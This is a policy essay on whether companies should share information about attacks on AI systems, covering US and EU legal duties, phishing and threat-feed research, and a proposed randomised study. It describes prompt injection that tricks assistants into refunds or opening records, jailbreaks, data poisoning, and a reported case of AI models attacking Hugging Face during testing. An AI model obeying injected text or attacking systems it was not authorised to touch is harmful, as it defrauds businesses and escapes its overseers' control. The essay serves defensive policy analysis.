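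Prompt injection fits these terms fairly well. Hidden text that gets an assistant to open other customers' records defeats a control that protects confidential information. Data poisoning also fits when an outsider breaks in and alters a company's training data. The case is weaker when somebody posts text openly online and a developer later collects it, as happened with DeepSeek R1, though a lawyer could still argue that the person who posted it was trying to corrupt the model.

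Jailbreaks are harder to classify. A user with a legitimate account may persuade a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon without leaking or changing anyone's data. The provider could argue that training the model to refuse such requests is a security control, but that training mainly protects the public from the model's answers, whereas the Act is about protecting information systems from attackers.

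The Act also excludes conduct that only violates a consumer's terms of service. This makes it unclear whether the Act covers adversarial distillation, although a campaign that uses thousands of fraudulent accounts arguably does more than break those terms. Courts could read any of these definitions differently. Daniel told Roll Call that the current definitions could arguably cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but wanted Congress to add distillation and other new kinds of information.

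Companies have a second, weaker assurance on antitrust. In April 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission published a policy statement on sharing cyber threat information. They said properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The statement has no expiry date, so it would not lapse with the Act. However, it only describes how the two agencies approach enforcement, so a competitor or customer could still sue.

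The statement does not mention jailbreaks or poisoning either, but its reasoning seems to apply to the exact text of a jailbreak or a description of a poisoned file. It applies less clearly to an account of how a provider trained its model to resist the jailbreak, because that account may reveal business plans. If several providers went beyond sharing information and agreed to stop serving a particular reseller, a court might see this as a boycott, which the Act's antitrust exemption does not allow. Companies fighting distillation therefore have good reason to ask for clearer guidance.

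### A council without its predecessor's protections

Sending a competitor an internet address is legally simpler than discussing a company's weaknesses in a meeting. From 2006, American companies and agencies could hold such discussions through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The Department of Homeland Security dismantled it in 2025 and about 15 months later set up a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI).

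Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that, under CIPAC, executives could discuss incidents in a group with some protection against antitrust and regulatory trouble. DHS's filing for ANCHOR-CI omits these protections. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said industry leaders had relied on them to talk candidly about vulnerabilities.

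The 2015 Act can replace only part of what they lost. A hospital that describes an attacker's method at a council meeting is probably sharing an indicator, so the Act should protect that disclosure while the law remains in force. But the hospital might also want to say that it has postponed replacing old equipment because it cannot afford to, and ask whether others have done the same. This would help the council understand the sector's weaknesses, but it looks much more like business planning than a threat indicator. The Act may therefore not protect it, and a regulator or a patient's lawyer might use it against the hospital.

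Companies have an interest in asking for as much legal protection as possible. If the protection were too broad, a company might try to use it to hide negligence from the people it had harmed. A narrower rule could stop people from using what a company said at a meeting as evidence, but let them prove the same facts in other ways. Without some protection like this, executives may come to the meetings but say little.

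ANCHOR-CI covers physical as well as cyber threats, and attacks on AI systems would be at most a small part of its work. Its legal terms still matter to AI companies because the planned AI-ISAC, like ANCHOR-CI, would need companies and officials to speak frankly with each other.

### What companies must report in Europe

Two European Union laws give companies reporting duties that can cover attacks on AI systems, although lawmakers did not write either law specifically for that purpose. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for digital products, and the AI Act regulates AI systems and the largest models.

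| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadlines | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (reporting since 11 September 2026) | Manufacturers of software and devices sold in the EU | A vulnerability in the product that attackers are exploiting | Early warning in 24 hours; details in 72 hours; final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround | A national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
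| Cyber Resilience Act (same date) | The same manufacturers | A severe incident that affects the product's security | Early warning in 24 hours; details in 72 hours; final report a month later | The same bodies |
| AI Act (since 2 August 2025) | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones | A serious incident, such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

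The AI Act's deadline for reporting incidents is vague, but a voluntary code of practice sets specific ones. Providers that follow the code send a first report within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, and ten days of a death. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these providers, including with fines, since August 2026.

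The AI Act separately requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Lawmakers planned for this duty to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until 2028. A company that sells such a system should check which date now applies.

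Suppose the six-person company offers its assistant as an app that European shops install, and a fraudster uses hidden text to obtain refunds. The weakness would probably count as an actively exploited vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act, so the company would have to send a warning within 24 hours of learning of it. It would also have to inform the affected users. The Act exempts very small firms from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but the company would still have to report the vulnerability.

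If the shops used the assistant only through a website, the Cyber Resilience Act might not apply, since it generally excludes stand-alone online services. A stolen sofa refund would fall well short of a serious incident under the AI Act. The model provider would have nothing to report and might never learn about the attack. The same attack can therefore create different duties, depending on how the company delivers its product and how much harm follows.

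The 14 days allowed for a final report start when a fix or workaround becomes available, which may not happen with a flaw in a model. Requiring an employee to approve every refund would probably count as a workaround, so the six-person company could finish its report. A provider whose model remains open to a jailbreak might have no comparable measure, in which case the 14 days would never start.

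### Do reporting duties make companies guarded?

The best argument for compulsory reporting is that it covers companies that would never report voluntarily. A legal duty applies to companies that stay out of SAFE, and to members of the Frontier Model Forum that would prefer not to disclose their worst incident. It also lets an authority compare similar incidents at companies that do not share information with each other.

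The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies may share less with one another if the law requires them to report. Lawyers may also cut reports to the legal minimum, and companies may look less hard for attacks, because the 24-hour deadline starts only when a manufacturer becomes aware of a problem.

An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose companies notice 20 of 100 attacks and voluntarily report two of them to the authority. A new duty then makes them report 80% of the attacks they notice, but they cut back their monitoring and notice only ten of the next 100. The authority now receives eight reports instead of two, while the companies miss 90 attacks instead of 80. A duty could just as well make managers pay for better monitoring, but a rise in reports would not prove that anyone was safer.

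European lawmakers anticipated some of these problems in the Cyber Resilience Act. Under the Act, reporting does not in itself increase a company's liability, and companies can voluntarily report near misses through the same system without taking on extra duties. These rules protect companies better than SAFE does, although they do not remove liability for the original mistake. Product security duties also make deliberate ignorance risky, because a manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities for as long as it supports the product.

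A compulsory report still does not reach most of the people who could use it. It goes first to the authorities, who pass it to their counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. The authorities can delay this if spreading the report would be dangerous. Another developer with a similar assistant may hear nothing until somebody publishes a warning. Coalitions can warn other developers better, because members can tell their peers directly what to look for.

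The United States may move somewhat closer to the European approach. In February 2026 CISA was still preparing a regulation under a 2022 law on cyber incident reporting by operators of critical infrastructure. On 12 November President Trump's AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks carried out with AI without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes, which cites Reuters. It also discussed standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share security information. The task force had not adopted any rule or legal protection.

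A government could avoid the worst of the conflict between compulsory and voluntary reporting by sending the two kinds of report to different bodies, as aviation does. An AI developer could have a legal duty to report a theft of model weights to a regulator, and a protected option to tell a separate body about an attack that almost worked. The second body would need a firm rule against passing reports to the regulator, because one well-publicised breach of confidence might stop companies from using it.

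## Does sharing make anyone safer?

The best evidence that sharing protects people comes from phishing, where researchers could see what happened when companies didn't share their findings. Studies of larger and more automated sharing schemes are less encouraging, and most measured the information shared rather than the attacks it prevented. Nobody appears to have made comparable measurements for attacks on AI systems, so the case for sharing there rests on a few incidents, expert opinion and whatever evidence carries over from ordinary cybersecurity.

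### Phishing sites that the wrong company knew about

Phishers copy a bank's website and email people a link to the copy, hoping they will type in their passwords. Many banks pay take-down companies to get these sites removed. For *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (2008), Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton examined six months of phishing-site lists from several sources, including two take-down companies.

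The two companies gave their lists to the researchers but not to each other. If Company B found a site imitating one of Company A's banks, it did not tell Company A, so Company A did not know to act. In Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, Moore says the company with the contract did not know about more than a third of the pages impersonating banks. Sites stayed up about five days longer if the responsible company never learned of them, and about two days longer if it learned late, according to *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the research.

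The same researchers found a similar gap at a single online business. In *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, Moore and Clayton (2008) tracked fake copies of the business's websites on free hosting services in January 2008. The 240 copies the business knew about lasted 4.3 hours on average, while the 155 it missed lasted 114.7 hours.

This comparison was observational, so the missed sites may have differed in other ways. For example, phishers may have advertised them in fewer emails, so fewer people complained. Half of the missed sites were gone within 29 hours, so a minority of very long-lived sites raised the average. Still, the gap is very large and the explanation is simple, since a company cannot ask for the removal of a site it has not heard of.

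Clayton (2008), in *Co-operating to tackle “phishing”?*, estimated how much money the longer lifetimes put at risk over six months.

| | Company A's banks | Company B's banks |
|---|---|---|
| Money at risk without sharing | $276 million | $32 million |
| Estimated money at risk with sharing | $113 million | $28.5 million |
| Reduction | $163 million | $3.5 million |

The dollar figures come from a model the researchers called "rough and ready", so they are much less reliable than the measured lifetimes. But they illustrate why the companies did not cooperate. Company A's banks would have received 98% of the benefit, and Company B would have been helping a competitor for very little in return. Clayton suggested that the banks, which paid the bills, should force the companies to share.

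In a comment on the blog post, Eric Olson, an executive at the security firm Cyveillance, argued that the best companies spent heavily on finding phishing sites and would leave the business if they had to give the results to weaker rivals. Olson had an obvious interest in the matter, but the research cannot rule out that companies would leave, because it estimated the benefit of pooling lists they had already paid to produce. The researchers cited the antivirus industry as a counterexample, because its companies had shared samples of malicious code since the early 1990s.

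### What threat feeds miss

Many organisations now receive indicators through automatically updated lists called feeds. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and eight feeds of malicious file fingerprints, mostly using data from December 2017 to July 2018. Some feeds were public, some were paid, and others came from an exchange that Facebook ran for hundreds of organisations.

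To test how much the feeds missed, the researchers used a block of more than 16 million internet addresses that had hardly any normal traffic. Computers that contacted many of these addresses in a few minutes were probably scanning the internet for weak machines. The researchers counted 20.7 million such scanners in three months. Together, the feeds that were supposed to list scanners contained 1.7% of them. Many of the scanners were small and may have posed little danger to any one company, but the feeds contained only about 10% of those that had contacted more than 10,000 addresses in a day.

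The feeds also contained mistakes. Of the 47 address feeds, 33 included at least one address that was unreachable on the internet at the time, and in 13 feeds more than 1% of the addresses were unreachable. Some feeds listed addresses belonging to popular services such as GitHub and Dropbox. A company that automatically blocked everything on such a feed could cut its staff off from tools they needed.

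Expensive feeds have similar gaps. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared feeds from two leading vendors. Feeds like these cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For the 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators appeared in both feeds. When an indicator did appear in both, one vendor listed it on average more than a month after the other, though this comparison used only a few dozen indicators.

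Overlap can also give a rough idea of how much each vendor missed. Over five months, the second vendor listed 13% of the first vendor's indicators, and the first listed 1.3% of the second's. If the two had searched independently for the same things, these percentages would be estimates of how much each vendor found. Together they would have found

1 − (1 − 0.13) × (1 − 0.013) ≈ 14%

of everything there was to find. The real figure could be much higher, because the vendors probably watched different networks, which reduces overlap without meaning that either missed much on its own network.

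Low overlap is a good argument for combining feeds, since each one adds indicators that the others lack. But the result for scanners shows that a combined list can still miss nearly everything. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals and found that customers cared more about saving analysts' time than about catching every threat. One customer, at an oil and gas company, said that a network of companies in the same sector often provided information earlier than the paid vendors did. This is only one person's impression, but it is some evidence for direct sharing between similar companies.

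### A coalition of 4,000 volunteers

In March 2020, in response to the pandemic, Joshua Saxe of the security company Sophos founded the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition. It was unusually open because anyone could join, and more than 4,000 people and organisations did so within three months. The coalition published a free list of malicious web domains. For *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) joined the coalition openly as researchers and tracked the list.

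The coalition accepted 738 people into the group for submitting indicators, but only 47 submitted any, and ten of those made 90% of the contributions. Only about 5% of the domains the group submitted reached the published list. Most of the list came from security companies.

The submissions usually failed because of the coalition's quality check. It automatically accepted a domain if at least ten of the scanners on VirusTotal flagged it as malicious, and dropped it if fewer than four did. This kept harmless websites off the list, but it also excluded new scams that most scanners did not yet detect, which the coalition most wanted to catch. Before the coalition adopted this check in April, the list was much shorter, and up to 73% of its domains were related to COVID-19. Afterwards the share was never above 3.6%, and more of the domains contained the word "whatsapp" than all the pandemic-related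 keywords combined.

Even so, the list did some good. Somebody had already acted against 58.4% of all its domains before the coalition listed them, for example by suspending them or adding them to web browsers' warnings. But this was true of only 25.1% of the 1,229 domains related to COVID-19, so the coalition was ahead of these defences on about 920 of them. Customers of the security companies whose scanners had flagged a domain may already have had protection, so the list probably helped other people most.

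Some of those people benefited without knowing that the coalition existed. Quad9, a service that blocks malicious websites for its users, appears to have started using the list in May 2020. But the researchers did not measure how many people avoided a scam because of the list. They described research on how well large sharing schemes work as "extremely sparse".

The volunteers also lost interest quickly. Activity peaked about a week and a half after the coalition began, and by July members were writing fewer than ten public posts a day. A tool that let members check submissions themselves might have caught some of the newer scams, but it arrived in June, when most members had already stopped taking part.

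### The US government's automated feed

CISA has run a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing since 2016. Companies and government agencies send it indicators and automatically receive other participants' indicators in return. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, who audits the department, has reviewed the service several times. The figures below come from the inspector general's 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

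| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The total number of indicators fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one government participant that had shared about nine million of them stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 because a cybersecurity platform joined and supplied 89% of the indicators available to all participants. As in the pandemic coalition, nearly everything shared came from a few contributors.

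The service costs about $1 million a month to run. If it cost the same in both years, each indicator cost about $11 in 2023 and just over $1 in 2024. Nobody knows how many of the extra indicators stopped an attack, so the lower cost per indicator doesn't show that the service became ten times better value.

Earlier audits had found problems with the quality of the information. DHS OIG (2020) attributed slow improvement to too few participants sharing, delays in receiving technical standards, and a lack of staff. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had still made limited progress on quality, even though participation had grown in 2019 and 2020. According to The Record's report on a 2024 audit, participation then collapsed, partly because CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supplied data.

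For the 2025 review, auditors asked 135 participants for their views on the service. Only ten replied, all of them private organisations, and they said they found it useful and effective. Participants who find a service useful are probably more willing to answer questions about it, so these replies are weak evidence of what the other 125 think.

### What carries over to AI

The phishing research is probably the best guide to AI attacks that leave traces a computer can block. A company needs only the name and version number of a poisoned software library to stop installing it. Companies can similarly block the internet addresses and payment details used for adversarial distillation, which may be one reason leading AI companies have reportedly cooperated on that problem.

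An attacker can reword a jailbreak or prompt injection, so a filter that blocks the exact text may fail against the next version. A provider may have to train its model to resist the whole method, and an application developer may have to change what its product is allowed to do. A warning about data poisoning can create even more work, because the provider has to check whether its training data contains the bad documents and may have to retrain the model.

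Sharing helps most when defenders are slow mainly because they don't know about a threat. In the study of the online business, fake sites the business knew about lasted 96% less time than those it missed, because removing a known site took only a few hours. Suppose instead that an AI provider learns about a jailbreak five days sooner because of a warning, but needs 60 days to retrain its model. The model is then vulnerable for 60 days instead of 65, a reduction of only 8%.

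Sharing becomes much more valuable if there is a quick temporary fix. If the six-person software company can switch off automatic refunds within a day of hearing about an attack, a warning that arrives five days sooner cuts its exposure from six days to one. A coalition should therefore try to send a temporary fix with each warning, even if the permanent one will take months. A warning could save far more than five days if the company would otherwise have noticed the attack only when it did its annual accounts.

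Recipients also need a reason to act. Moore and Clayton found that websites containing images of child sexual abuse took about 30 days on average to remove in 2007, longer than phishing sites, even though the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, already knew about them and hardly anyone would defend leaving them up. They attributed the difference mainly to incentives. Banks pay companies to pursue phishing sites persistently, while the hotline passed reports about foreign websites to organisations in other countries and depended on them to act. An AI coalition could have the same problem if it warns companies that would suffer little harm from an attack.

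The pandemic coalition's quality check also offers a lesson for an AI coalition. Sharing only the jailbreaks that several members' existing filters recognise would reduce false alarms, but the coalition would then mostly share attacks that its members could already stop. It would do better to have somebody try each reported attack on a few models, and to label it as unconfirmed until then.

Measuring what an AI coalition misses will be harder. Researchers were able to count internet scanners because the scanners contacted addresses that nobody used. For prompt injection, they could similarly set up decoy assistants, publish the assistants' email addresses and record any hidden instructions that arrive. This would catch attacks that criminals send out widely, but not a fraud aimed at one furniture shop.

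### Two disclosures in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during a test its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Anthropic then checked its own records and found three incidents. AI models were the attackers in these cases, not the targets, but Anthropic's check is among the clearest public examples of one AI company learning from another's security failure.

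OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to look, and without it Anthropic might have found its three incidents much later or not at all. A company that runs thousands of tests cannot carefully examine every record, and a problem is much easier to search for once somebody has described it. After finding an old incident, the company can still warn anyone affected and change how it runs its tests.

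However, none of this required a standing coalition. OpenAI made its disclosure in public, so a company could act on it without belonging to any group. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum and may also have discussed the matter privately, but the public disclosure is enough to explain what happened. The draft plan for SAFE came out after the disclosures, so it may have resulted from them but cannot have caused them.

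A coalition might still have helped by passing on technical details that OpenAI would not publish, or by telling smaller companies how to search their own records. OpenAI also had less to gain by staying silent about the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face could have gone public itself. A confidential channel would probably be more useful for near misses, though the events of July cannot show whether companies would use it.

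### What the experts think

People who work on AI security generally think that sharing is worthwhile. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society. Their scores put better sharing of information and incidents second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Playbooks for responding to incidents came third for cost-effectiveness, which suggests that helping companies act on a warning may be better value than setting up new ways to send one.

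These experts may know of confidential cases in which a warning prevented an attack, so their opinion has some value as evidence. But they were judging a proposal for "dedicated, trusted systems", and the systems that companies actually build may work much less well than the proposed ones. Some may also already take part in exchanges, and people tend to value projects they have chosen to join. The Frontier Model Forum's report that its channel improved members' security has a similar weakness, because the Forum is assessing its own work.

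The authors' declared interests are a smaller concern here. Three authors work at Irregular, whose researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The authors say their companies might benefit from some of the recommendations, including those on testing, auditing and rules for agents, but they do not list information sharing among these.

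### A study that could measure the effect

Comparing members of a coalition with other companies would not be enough to show whether sharing makes them safer. Companies that join are probably better staffed and more worried about security, so they might fix flaws faster even without sharing. Comparing members before and after they join is also unreliable, because models and public guidance improve over time.

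A coalition could avoid both problems by admitting members in stages and choosing the order at random. Suppose 60 small application developers apply. The coalition divides them into three groups of 20 and admits one group every four months.

| Months | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Waiting | Waiting | Waiting |
| 5–8 | Member | Waiting | Waiting |
| 9–12 | Member | Member | Waiting |
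| 13–16 | Member | Member | Member |

The main outcome would be how long each company takes to fix flaws that the coalition already knows about. With the companies' permission, researchers would regularly run harmless versions of known attacks against each product and record when each attack stopped working. For example, researchers could hide an instruction to refund a fictional order in a complaint and check whether the assistant tried to follow it.

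Suppose all three groups take 40 days on average to fix a flaw in the first four months. In the next four months, Group 1 takes 12 days and the groups that are still waiting take 30. Group 1 has improved by 28 days, but the others have improved by 10 without joining, perhaps because a provider updated its model. The estimated effect of membership is therefore

(40 − 12) − (40 − 30) = 18 days.

Successful attacks would be a more meaningful outcome than time to fix, but there would probably be too few of them to compare. If each company had a 5% chance of a serious incident in a year, 60 companies would have about three between them. Even if membership halved the risk, the difference in incidents could easily be due to chance. Researchers should still record incidents, since several studies together might reveal a pattern.

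They should also test some flaws that the coalition has not warned anyone about. Economists have predicted that companies may spend less on their own security once they receive information from others. If members fixed the flaws they were warned about faster but fixed other flaws more slowly, measuring only the main outcome would make the coalition look better than it was.

The hardest problem is that some benefits would spread to the companies still waiting. If a member reports an attack and the model provider fixes it for everyone, all three groups become safer, and the comparison would underestimate the coalition's value. Researchers could partly deal with this by recording whether each fix came from the provider or the application developer, and by counting how many of the provider's fixes began with a member's report.

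It would also be wrong to leave companies exposed to serious danger for the sake of a study. The coalition should send urgent warnings to everyone who has applied and use only less serious flaws for the comparison. If a test revealed a serious weakness in a product, the researchers should tell the company immediately, even though this would spoil that measurement.

SAFE would be well placed to run such a study if the study starts before most members have joined. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, too few to divide into groups, but it could randomise warnings instead. It would send each minor jailbreak to three randomly chosen members immediately and to the other three a week later, then compare how long each member remained vulnerable. With 100 jailbreaks, the Forum could reasonably estimate how much a week's earlier warning helps, and publish the result without revealing the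 jailbreaks.
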